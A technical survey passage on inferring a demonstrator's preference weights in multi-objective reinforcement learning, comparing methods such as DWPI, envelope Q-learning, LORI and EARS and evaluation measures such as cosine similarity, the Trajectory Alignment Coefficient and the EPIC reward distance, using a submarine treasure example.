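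The perfect score in Deep Sea Treasure, the only environment where Lu and colleagues could check the answers exactly, also doesn't show whether one neural network can learn all preferences. The agent there is a set of 101 separately trained tables, so the repeated training still happens, but at the start. The researchers report that the neural network was slower in such simple environments and sometimes failed to converge.

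A network also needs enough training on weights close to those it will be tested on. Suppose a program draws Traffic's five weights uniformly. The chance that the weights on steps, items, traffic rules and walls all fall within 0.02 of those for "fast and safe" is about 1 in 43,000. An agent trained for 20,000 episodes would probably never see such a vector and would have to generalize from less similar ones. More episodes help, and so does drawing more weights from the regions of interest, but the observer may not know in advance where those regions are.

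Källström and Heintz later proposed a version that also learns a model of its environment, in *Model-Based Actor-Critic for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions*.

### Inferring a range instead of a number

Long before DWPI, Barrett and Narayanan introduced convex hull value iteration in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008). This modified form of value iteration computes the best policies for all linear preferences at once.

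At each step of value iteration, Barrett and Narayanan keep every return vector that is best for some weights, whereas the ordinary algorithm keeps only the highest expected reward. For the submarine, they would keep A, B and C and drop D, the policy that no weights favour. The result covers every preference exactly, but computing it requires a model of the environment, and the sets of vectors can become large with many objectives.

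Lu and colleagues explain how to infer a preference from these sets. Each action by the demonstrator rules out the weights under which another action would have been better. Suppose the submarine passes the nearest treasure first and comes to a fork after three moves, where it can take the decent treasure or carry on to the best one:

- The demonstrator passes the nearest treasure. This makes sense only if the weight on treasure is at least 0.3.
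- At the fork, the demonstrator takes the decent treasure, worth 8 for one more move, and turns down the best one, worth 12 for seven more. This makes sense only if the weight is at most 0.6.

Together the two choices give a range of 0.3 to 0.6, which is exactly B's weight region. DWPI would output 0.45 for the same demonstration, without indicating how far off that estimate could be.

A range is also more reliable when a policy is missing. If the agent never learned C, nothing would rule out weights above 0.6, and the range would be 0.3 to 1. That is too wide, but it still contains the true weight, whereas DWPI's estimate of 0.65 would be wrong for every demonstrator who follows B.

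DWPI has the advantage when demonstrators are imperfect. If the demonstrator passed the nearest treasure by accident, the range of possible weights would start at 0.3 even though the true weight was lower. Several mistakes can contradict one another and leave no possible weights. The observer must then find the weights with the smallest regret, as the linear program in apprenticeship learning does, instead of assuming that every action was optimal.

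### Envelope Q-learning

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) applies a similar idea to neural networks. One of its examples is a program that answers spoken requests about weather or navigation. Some users care only about getting the right answer, so the program should ask them more questions, while others also want a short conversation.

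The method is called envelope Q-learning. When the agent updates its estimates for one weight vector, it also considers what it has learned under others. Suppose it found policy C while practising on a weight of 0.9 and is now practising on 0.65. It can calculate that C is worth 4.3 under the new weight and B only 3.8, so it switches to C without finding the far treasure again. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan prove that the basic version of the update converges, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a large neural network will learn well in practice.

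As Lu and colleagues describe it, inferring a preference with this agent requires scores rather than demonstrations. The observer runs the trained agent with different weights and receives one score per run, calculated from the hidden preference. The weights with the highest score are taken as the inferred preference. A score can carry much more information than a demonstration. For example, if a run of policy B scores exactly 0.8, then 12w − 4 = 0.8, so the hidden weight must be 0.4. But few people could score a run that precisely, and those who could would have little need for the inference.

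Researchers still build on envelope Q-learning. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) uses it to act on preferences that a second network generates as circumstances change. The paper treats the algorithm as interchangeable with any other agent that can act on many preferences.

### Successor features and behaviour foundation models

Successor features are a policy's expected totals for each feature from a given state and action onwards. If the features are the objectives, these totals are the expected return vector from that point. An agent that stores them for several policies can compute each policy's value under new weights with one multiplication, then take the action with the highest value. If the stored totals are accurate, the agent does at least as well under those weights as the best stored policy.

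To infer the preference, the observer can compare the demonstrator's returns with those of the stored policies. Suppose the agent has stored only A and C, and the demonstrator's return is (-4, 8). That return beats A's when the weight on treasure is above 0.3 and C's when it is below 0.6. The observer gets the right range, 0.3 to 0.6, even though the agent has never learned B. The stored policies need to provide good alternatives to the demonstrator's choice, so a small collection may be enough.

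Behaviour foundation models apply a related idea on a larger scale. They learn a family of policies from a large body of recorded behaviour, without any particular reward. A reward or demonstration can later be used to select a policy from that family. Pirotta and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can imitate a new demonstrator from a few examples, without further reinforcement learning.

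Imitation alone doesn't reveal a preference, because the numbers that select a policy inside such a model aren't weights on time and treasure. But if the observer knows the reward for each objective, the model can provide a policy for every candidate weight vector, and the observer can compare returns as before. How well this works depends on whether the recorded behaviour covered the relevant parts of the environment. For example, if the data includes nothing from the far side of the sea, the observer can't use the model to estimate the return from a trip there.

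### Several demonstrators

DWPI learns from its own runs and assumes that the objectives are known. Demonstrators with different preferences can make it possible to learn the objectives' rewards as well. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts with only two sets of demonstrations, from experts with different preferences. It gradually generates policies for other trade-offs, then trains a single model to reproduce all of them. A user can pick a trade-off by giving the model a preference.

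Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, infer a reward vector for each expert and penalise differences between the vectors, on the assumption that the experts share the same objectives and differ only in how they weigh them. A separate network, much like DWPI's second network, predicts the preference behind each recorded run. They report competitive results when few runs have preference labels or the labels are noisy, and nearly expert-level performance when all runs are labelled.

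Such methods are useful when nobody can write down the rewards, but a predicted weight is then only as meaningful as the inferred objective it applies to.

### Demonstrators who learn or change their minds

All the inference methods so far assume that the demonstrator wants the same thing throughout and, apart from occasional mistakes, knows how to get it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a demonstrator who is still learning. They consider two kinds of learner: one whose average shortfall compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time, and one whose behaviour approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy. For each kind, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that no guarantee is possible.

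Suppose the submarine's demonstrator takes the nearest treasure (policy A) on the first 40 runs, then discovers policy B and follows it for the next 60. The average return is (-2.8, 5.2). Only a weight of 0.3, the border between A and B, explains this average exactly, while the last 60 runs alone are consistent with any weight in B's region. An observer who averages all 100 runs, as step 4 of DWPI does, mistakes the demonstrator's early ignorance of B for a weaker interest in treasure.

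A changing preference causes a similar problem. If someone follows B with a weight of 0.4 in half of the runs and C with a weight of 0.8 in the other half, the average fits only a weight of 0.6, which they never had.

Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, present Dynamic Preference Inference, a method for weights that change over time. The agent works out what its own priorities should be as its situation changes, for example when it is waiting in a queue for food and running out of energy. Despite its name, the method doesn't infer a demonstrator's preference.

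One network reads the last three states and produces a probability distribution over weight vectors. The program draws eight candidates from it and keeps the one with the highest estimated return for the agent. The agent, which is conditioned on the weights, then acts on that choice. The network and the agent train together, and 150,000 steps in a maze take about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

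Cao and colleagues tested the agent in environments where deadlines, hazards and energy costs change suddenly. They ran 200 episodes for each of ten seeds, and the success rates were:

| Method | Queue | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning with rule-based weights | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed weights | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Agent rewarded only for success | 46.9% | 61.1% |
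| Hand-written weights with extra information | 49.3% | 62.9% |

Changing the weights clearly helped compared with the fixed and rule-based versions. But an ordinary agent that had a single reward for success and inferred no preference did slightly better in both environments, though it collected much lower total rewards (−5.6 against 10.3 in the queue and −15.3 against 30.2 in the maze).

There are no true weights to compare with the inferred ones, so Cao and colleagues show that the inferred weights point in a similar direction to the rewards the agent is receiving, and more so after a sudden change. This is weak evidence that the weights are right, because training directly encourages them to line up with the agent's returns.

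The same feature makes the method unsuitable for inferring a demonstrator's preference. All three of the submarine's policies have a negative total for time and a positive one for treasure. Choosing the weights that give the highest weighted return would therefore put all the weight on treasure, whether the demonstrator followed A, B or C. The method also pulls the weights towards being equal, which would make this result less extreme but wouldn't add any information about the demonstrator.

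*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach with teams. Each agent generates a new preference at every step from its local observations, and that preference guides both its actions and its learning. An observer would find it difficult to infer such an agent's preferences, since no single weight vector describes a whole run.

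## Can an inferred preference be scored from weights and trajectories alone?

An observer can also score an inferred preference without running any agent. If the true weights are available, as in a simulation, the observer only has to compare two short lists of numbers, the true weights and the inferred ones. If they aren't, the observer can check whether the inferred weights rank trajectories (records of individual runs) in the order the demonstrator would.

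### Measuring the error in the weights

Let w be the true weights and ŵ the inferred ones. Five scores are common:

- Squared error adds up (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)² over the objectives, and mean squared error divides that sum by the number of objectives. One large miss counts for more than several small ones.
- L1 error adds up |ŵᵢ − wᵢ|. It runs from 0 to 2 and measures how much weight is in the wrong place, however it is spread out.
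- Cosine similarity is w · ŵ / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖). It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths.
- KL divergence treats the weights as probabilities and adds up wᵢ ln(wᵢ/ŵᵢ). It is harshest on an inference that gives almost no weight to something the demonstrator cares about.
- Region accuracy is the share of test cases in which ŵ selects the same best policy as w.

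Here is how they judge two inferences in the submarine example, where the best policy changes at treasure weights of 0.3 and 0.6:

| Score | True 0.31, inferred 0.29 | True 0.58, inferred 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the treasure weight | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0004 | 0.0529 |
| L1 error | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| KL divergence | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| Weight region | wrong (A, not B) | right (B) |
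| Utility lost | 0.10 | 0 |

The first inference does better on all four numerical scores, and the second does better on region accuracy. But region accuracy is all or nothing, so the small loss of 0.10 counts as a complete failure.

Like the weights, the numerical scores depend on the units. Treasure weights of 0.58 and 0.35 differ by 0.23, but the difference shrinks to 0.09 if treasure is counted in tens. Region accuracy doesn't change, because the weight regions move along with the weights.

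With more objectives, a small but important difference in weights can have almost no effect on the overall similarity score. In the Traffic environment, the true weights for "fast and safe" and "slow and safe" have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so an observer who mixed up the two styles would get a nearly perfect score.

KL divergence is infinite if an inferred weight is zero and the true one isn't, so Lu and colleagues replaced zeros with 0.00001 in their 2023 preprint. The choice of replacement can change the score a lot. For "fast and safe", MWAL put all the weight on steps, which gives a KL divergence of about 10 with this replacement but would give about 21 with 0.0000000001.

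The choice of score also affects how large an improvement looks. Lu and colleagues report that, with perfect demonstrations in Traffic, DWPI's mean squared error in the weights was 97.7% lower than random search's, while its error in utility was 60.56% lower. Even the root mean squared error in the weights was 6.6 times smaller, compared with 2.5 times for the error in utility.

### How good is a cosine similarity of 0.99?

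*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) uses L1 error and cosine similarity to evaluate a method that infers weights from comparisons rather than demonstrations. A simulated user compares pairs of policies for a thermostat that must balance energy efficiency against comfort. The user's answers are noisy, so the user sometimes picks the worse policy. The method resamples the answers many times and fits weights to each sample by logistic regression, which gives a range of plausible preferences.

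The true weights were (0.3, 0.7), and the average inferred weights over 20 seeds were (0.232, 0.768). Cherukuri and Lala also compared their method with three simpler ones over ten seeds:

| Method | L1 error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.3544 | 0.9432 |
| Fixed weights, no learning | 0.4297 | 0.9125 |
| One logistic regression | 0.1393 | 0.9905 |
| Cherukuri and Lala | 0.1363 | 0.9938 |

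Random weights score 0.94 on cosine similarity, so a high score is much easier to get than it seems. Non-negative weights can't point in opposite directions, and with only two objectives most guesses point in roughly the right direction. An observer who ignored the data and always answered (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.93. The L1 errors separate the methods more clearly, with learning from the user's answers cutting the error by more than half.

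The new method's lead over a single logistic regression is tiny and may not be real. The table's figures match the L1 error (0.136) and cosine similarity (0.9938) of the average answer, (0.232, 0.768). Scoring each run separately would give the same figures only if the runs hardly varied. But in another experiment, with 15 seeds, the same method had a mean L1 error of 0.259 with a standard deviation of 0.117. The table's figures may therefore have been computed from the average answer, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

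In that other experiment, one version of the method also has an L1 error of 3.2. The L1 distance between two sets of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1 is at most 2, so some of the preferences this version inferred did not meet those conditions.

Cherukuri and Lala also prove that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of objectives and ε is the allowed error in the weights. Halving the allowed error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. Like the scores, this guarantee concerns the weights, and none of the reported measures shows whether a thermostat using the inferred weights would behave as the user wanted. Cherukuri and Lala describe the paper as purely theoretical in its checklist and report the experiments in an appendix, so the experiments are best read as a demonstration.

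### Scoring a ranking of trajectories

Another approach compares what the weights imply about trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) presents the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's ranking of trajectories. TAC first appeared in a workshop paper, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* (Muslimani, 2024), which argued that people usually judge a reward function by how well an agent trains on it, and that this may not reflect what they wanted.

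To compute the coefficient, take every pair of trajectories and check whether the person and the reward function agree on which is better. Without ties, the formula is:

TAC = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

TAC measures rank correlation with tau-b, a variant of the standard Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. It runs from −1 for a completely reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, and 0 means that half the pairs agree. The person can rank all the trajectories or only some of them.

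Muslimani and colleagues point out that the coefficient can use a person's ranking in place of a true reward function. It is also unaffected by potential shaping, which can't change the order of complete runs from the same starting state. Reward distances such as EPIC also avoid training an agent, but they compare two reward functions, so they can't use a person's ranking directly.

In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, the coefficient raised the success rate at picking reward functions that produced good policies by 41%. It also made the task less mentally demanding, and nine of the 11 preferred to have it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners used it while tuning reward functions by hand. Their final reward functions led to higher task success, and their perceived workload was 30% lower, though they still went through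 40 versions.

The follow-up also uses the coefficient as a training objective for learning rewards. This can work well, but a high coefficient on the training trajectories is no longer independent evidence. A search that stops at the first match with the demonstrator has the same problem. The observer needs a ranking of other trajectories to check the result.

### Why use rankings instead of training policies?

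Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, wanted to infer rewards for tasks where running an agent is expensive or dangerous. Their method is called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). It has two stages:

1. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of measurable objectives as computer code. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.
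2. The program invents trajectories by choosing a total for each objective. A person or a language model says which of two invented trajectories is better, and the program fits the weights to the answers.

An invented trajectory may be physically impossible, such as one in which a strict lockdown has no effect on infections. A person's comparison of such trajectories can still show how they trade one objective against another.

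Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues evaluated the inferred rewards with TAC on 500 real trajectories per case. They chose TAC over training policies partly because training any policy in their environments takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal one is intractable. One task, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, runs for 5,760 steps. They also chose TAC because it checks how a reward function ranks all the trajectories, while a trained policy shows only what that function ranks highest.

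*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* adds a third reason to avoid training an agent: a reward may be blamed for failed training. But it also argues that existing methods that skip training use the available judgements too coarsely, and it proposes another coefficient instead.

The experiments cover pandemic policy, insulin and highway driving, with two true reward functions for each. In the most realistic test, a language model read a description of the goals like one that a careful person might write. It then either wrote a reward function directly or answered the comparisons for EARS. The coefficients for four of the six reward functions were:

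| Task and goal | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict, stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: health first | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Highway: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A coefficient of 0.85 means about 92.5% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with 63.5% for a coefficient of 0.27. The improvement for "health first" is therefore large, although the lower score varied greatly between seeds, and there were only three. EARS did worse than direct writing on the highway reward that balances speed against safe distances.

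For the remaining pandemic reward, EARS reached only 0.32 even with a more detailed description. When a simulated person with the true reward gave the answers, EARS reached 0.73. The chosen objectives could therefore express the reward fairly well, and the language model's answers were probably the main problem.

The scores with simulated people may be somewhat too high. The true rewards apply only to real trajectories, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged invented ones by fitting a translation that reproduced the true ranking of the 500 evaluation trajectories. They used this translation to answer the comparisons, then scored EARS on the same 500 trajectories. The tests that used a language model's answers don't have this problem.

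This evaluation also required some training, since the 500 trajectories came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward. But the researchers could reuse those trajectories for every inferred reward, so a few training runs were enough to score more than a hundred reward functions.

### The same rank correlation, different behaviour

The submarine example shows how rankings and retraining can disagree. Here is how each set of weights ranks the three policies:

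| Treasure weights | True ranking | Inferred ranking | Rank correlation | Retraining test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 0.31, inferred 0.29 | B, A, C | A, B, C | 1/3 | fails |
| True 0.58, inferred 0.35 | B, C, A | B, A, C | 1/3 | passes |

In each case, two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is reversed, so the rank correlation is 1/3. Reversing A and B in the first case changes the winner, but reversing A and C in the second does not, because the submarine chooses neither.

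Retraining shows only which policy comes first, so a match may hide serious mistakes further down the ranking. Suppose policy B becomes unavailable. With weights of 0.31 and 0.29, which failed the retraining test, the submarine would choose A either way and lose nothing. With a true weight of 0.58 and an inferred weight of 0.35, which passed, it would choose A instead of C and lose 2.6 units of utility.

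Rank correlation detects both mistakes, but it doesn't show which is worse, because it counts every reversed pair equally. A reversal with a loss of 0.10 has the same effect on the score as one with a loss of 2.6.

The score also depends on which trajectories are compared. Suppose the observer adds policy D, at (-7, 9), which is not the best policy under any weights. The rank correlation rises to 2/3 for the first inference and falls to 0 for the second, though neither the weights nor the best policies have changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend TAC for a "sufficiently large and diverse set of evaluation trajectories". Even a large set can miss behaviour that only an agent trained on the inferred reward would discover, so a high score doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

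### Testing on comparisons that the method hasn't seen

Real demonstrators don't come with true weights, but they can compare trajectories. The observer can set some of their answers aside, infer the weights from the rest, and count how many of the held-out answers the weights predict correctly. If there are no ties and the held-out comparisons cover every pair in a set of trajectories, this accuracy contains the same information as TAC:

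TAC = 2 × accuracy − 1

Many comparisons are too easy to help distinguish between weights. For example, any weights that penalise time will rank a direct route above the same route with five wasted moves. To distinguish treasure weights of 0.35 and 0.58, the observer has to ask about A and C, because both weights produce the same ranking for A and B and for B and C. EARS uses this idea to choose its questions. One version looks for the pair on which the weights that fit all the answers so far produce the most strongly conflicting rankings.

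Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a model that gives the right answer a 51% chance scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Held-out likelihood, the probability that the inferred preference assigns to all the held-out data together, reflects this difference. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) reports log-likelihood, mean squared error and the reward collected by the learned policy as three separate metrics.

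The observer can calculate the likelihood of held-out demonstrations in the same way, given a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Suppose the submarine's demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with probabilities proportional to e^u, and follows B on six held-out runs and C on four. The two weights give these probabilities:

| Treasure weight | A | B | C | Log-likelihood of the ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
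| 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.44 | −7.1 |
| 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | −15.2 |

The ten runs are about 3,400 times as likely under 0.58 as under 0.35, although both weights make B the best policy.

The result depends heavily on the choice model. If the demonstrator instead follows B on every run, the likelihood is highest at a treasure weight of 0.45, the middle of B's region, even if the true weight is 0.58. This is because the choice model includes some chance of mistakes, which are least likely at 0.45. For a perfect demonstrator, who never makes mistakes, the likelihood therefore reflects the model's assumptions more than the demonstrator's preference.

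Demonstrations are also harder to score than comparisons. The observer can score a comparison from the utilities of just two trajectories, but to score a demonstration, the observer needs to know how good the alternatives were. In a large environment, that usually means calculating or learning a policy for each candidate preference, so scoring again requires training unless one agent can already handle all the preferences.

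### A clinical case: doctors who won't trade

Held-out comparisons can also reveal when no set of weights describes a demonstrator's preferences. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) studies decision-makers with lexicographic preferences, who put one objective first and consider the next only when the options are about equally good on the first.

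Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference (LORI) learns a reward function for each objective, along with a threshold below which a difference doesn't matter. It doesn't require the order of the objectives beforehand. It finds the rewards and thresholds that make the observed comparisons most likely.

Their first test is a simulation inspired by chemotherapy. Treatment shrinks a tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated doctors want to keep the average count above five, and only then to make the tumour as small as possible. They are poor demonstrators, choosing at random half the time. LORI learned from 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, and Hüyük and colleagues tested it on 1,000 more. They compared it with T-REX, which fits a single reward to comparisons, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one to demonstrations:

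| Method | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Root-mean-square error | Trained policy preferred to the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 0.323 | 65.6% |
| T-REX | 89.1% | 0.214 | 65.7% |
| LORI | 92.4% | 0.103 | 71.5% |

The optimal policy would be preferred to the doctors' policy 75.1% of the time. Hüyük and colleagues had to use such frequencies because two ordered rewards don't combine into a single utility, so they couldn't calculate regret.

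LORI is only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than T-REX, partly because many comparisons are easy to predict with any sensible reward. The test answers also contain noise, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them all. LORI had an advantage because the simulated answers came from the same kind of model that it fits. When the answers were generated from a single reward, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin.

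The second case uses real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. Giving an organ to one patient implies a preference for that match over giving the organ to anyone else on the waiting list. Hüyük and colleagues used records for 2019, which covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs and yielded about 2.45 million comparisons. For each match, they estimated the need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the benefit, the extra days of life the transplant would bring.

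T-REX fitted a weighted sum, 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need. The weights are 0.39 and 0.61 when scaled to sum to 1. Under these weights, a patient whose need is 65 days greater would lose the organ to someone who stood to gain at least 104 more days of life. LORI found that no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, but that benefit could decide when the difference was smaller.

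Nobody knows the true preference here, so Hüyük and colleagues compare LORI's ordering with how the organ allocation system works. The system offers organs according to how sick patients are, and doctors may then turn down an offer to wait for a more beneficial one. This fits LORI's ordering, but it also fits a weighted sum with more weight on need, so it is only moderate support for the ordering.

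A more informative test would look for cyclic choices, which Hüyük and colleagues show such thresholds can produce. Suppose patient 1 has 40 days' greater need than patient 2, who has 40 days' greater need than patient 3. Patient 1 would gain 100 fewer days from the organ than patient 2, who would gain 100 fewer than patient 3. LORI's rule prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, because the differences in need are below 65 days. But it prefers 1 to 3, where the difference is 80. Any weighted sum must get at least one of these three comparisons wrong, so many such cases among the held-out decisions would be evidence against a weighted sum.

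That test is fair only if the observer holds out whole organs rather than individual comparisons. Each organ yields about 620 comparisons on average, all from one decision. If they were split between fitting and testing, the fitting data would already show who received the organ.

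## Can two reward functions be compared without training a policy?

Two reward functions can be compared without training a policy if both are available. A reward distance is a number computed by comparing the rewards that the two functions give to the same individual moves. In a simulation, the experimenters know the true reward, so they can test an inferred reward by computing its distance from the true one instead of training a policy on it.

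Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted it to replace what they call the rollout method, which trains an agent on the learned reward and observes the agent's behavior. FTTC applies this method to preference weights and has the same two weaknesses, failed training and accidental matches.

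### How EPIC works

The first step removes potential shaping, which changes the reward for individual moves without changing the best policy. EPIC converts each reward function R to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters A, S and S′ stand for an action and two states drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward for moving from s to s′, adds the average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving s and an overall average.

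Take the submarine that starts between two doors, and consider three places: the start, the space behind the left door, and the treasure. Suppose the space behind the door has a potential of 5, there is no discounting, and each place is equally likely as a random state. Shaping then changes three parts of the formula for the move through the left door:

- The reward for the move itself rises by 5.
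- The average reward for leaving the space behind the door falls by 10/3, because the submarine loses 5 on leaving and regains it one time in three.
- The average reward for leaving the start rises by 5/3, because one destination in three carries the bonus.

The overall average stays the same, so the canonical reward changes by 5 − 10/3 − 5/3 = 0.

The second step takes a sample of moves and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

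D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. It runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones, and uncorrelated rewards score about 0.71. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation. The square root makes small disagreements look large, so a correlation of 0.98 already gives a distance of 0.1.

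The observer has to choose which moves to sample, for example those of an agent that acts at random. This choice is called the coverage distribution. If a state never appears in the samples, its rewards don't affect the distance. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible moves broadly.

They also prove that a small distance limits the regret. If an agent follows the best policy for reward R_B when the true reward is R_A, then

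regret ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K is at least 1, and is larger if the sample contains too few of the moves that the two optimal policies make. The bound also holds in environments that the observer hasn't tested, but K depends on the environment.

In practice the bound is loose. Suppose every true reward is +1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. The returns of any two policies can then differ by at most 200, but even with K = 1 the bound is 1,600 × D, so it adds no information unless the distance D is below 0.125.

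### Does the distance predict how well an agent will do?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the point maze that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. They learned four rewards by different methods and designed a fifth, "Mirage", to fool the distance. It matches the true reward except that it offers a larger reward at a false goal on the far side of a wall. They then trained nine agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances here come from a mixture of random and expert moves:

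| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true reward labels | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separates the two good rewards from the three bad ones in both mazes. It is less useful within each group. Mirage and the state-and-action reward led to almost the same returns, although their distances were 0.40 and 0.89.

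Mirage's distance from the true reward also depends heavily on the coverage distribution. It was 0.017 with only random moves and 0.00005 with only expert moves, both small because neither agent often went near the false goal. The choice of distribution affected the four learned rewards much less, changing their distances by less than a factor of two and leaving their order the same.

Skipping the retraining can make a bad reward look good, as happened with AIRL. The agents that learned alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. EPIC flagged both rewards as bad without training an agent.

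The saving in time depends on the precision required. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five reward functions for a simple task, in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line:

| Method | Time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small sample | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full sample | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| Training three agents per reward | 4.1 hours (estimated) | not given |

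EPIC was almost 900 times as fast as training with the small sample, but only about twice as fast with the full sample. EPIC calculates averages for every sampled move, so a sample eight times as large needs 64 times as many reward evaluations. The small sample is precise enough to distinguish 0.06 from 0.40 and needs only 8,192 steps in the environment, compared with a million for each trained agent.

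### The distance between two preferences

EPIC takes much less computation when the two rewards are weighted sums of the same known objectives. The following formula is derived here from EPIC's definition and doesn't come from Gleave and colleagues' paper.

Let R₁ to Rₙ be the rewards for the n objectives. A preference w gives the reward

R_w = w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ

The canonical form only adds, subtracts and averages rewards, so it is linear:

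C(R_w) = w₁C(R₁) + … + wₙC(Rₙ)

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the canonical objective rewards over the coverage distribution. Its entry in row i and column j is the covariance of C(Rᵢ) and C(Rⱼ). The covariance of two weighted sums follows directly from this matrix, so for two preferences w and v

ρ = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

and the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2) as before.

Suppose there are two objectives whose canonical rewards have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, which makes Σ the identity matrix. For the preferences (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), wᵀΣv is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. Dividing by √(0.58 × 0.52) gives ρ ≈ 0.84 and a distance of about 0.28. If the objectives are correlated, the same two preferences can be much closer together or further apart:

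| Correlation between the objectives | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| −0.8 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

How a person weighs two objectives hardly matters if moves that are good for one are usually good for the other, but it matters a lot if the objectives conflict.

With Σ equal to the identity, ρ is the cosine similarity between the weights. Unlike cosine similarity, the general formula accounts for correlations between objectives and doesn't depend on their units. For example, counting treasure in tens changes the weights and Σ in ways that cancel out. An objective that is purely a shaping term has a canonical reward of zero, so its weight has no effect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related score for inferred reward parameters, (θ* − θ̂)ᵀA(θ* − θ̂), where θ* and θ̂ are the true and inferred parameters and the matrix A determines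 how much each error counts. Doubling all the parameters changes this score but not ρ.

The observer has to estimate Σ only once per environment and coverage distribution. For the five objectives in Traffic, Σ has 15 distinct entries. Each further candidate requires only one small matrix product. Comparing all 4.6 million weight vectors on a grid of step 0.01 with a known true preference takes on the order of 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

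There is a trap in games that end. In Deep Sea Treasure, every move costs exactly one point, so the time reward is −1 on every move. The canonical form turns this constant into zero:

−1 − γ + 1 + γ = 0

The entries for time in Σ are then all zero, so any two preferences with some weight on treasure have a distance of 0. But the weight on time decides which of the ten treasures the submarine should go for. This happens because Gleave and colleagues assume runs that go on forever, where a constant reward per step can't change the best policy. To apply the formula to Deep Sea Treasure, the observer has to add a final state where the submarine stays forever and receives nothing, and include that state in the samples. The time reward then varies, because it stops when the game ends.

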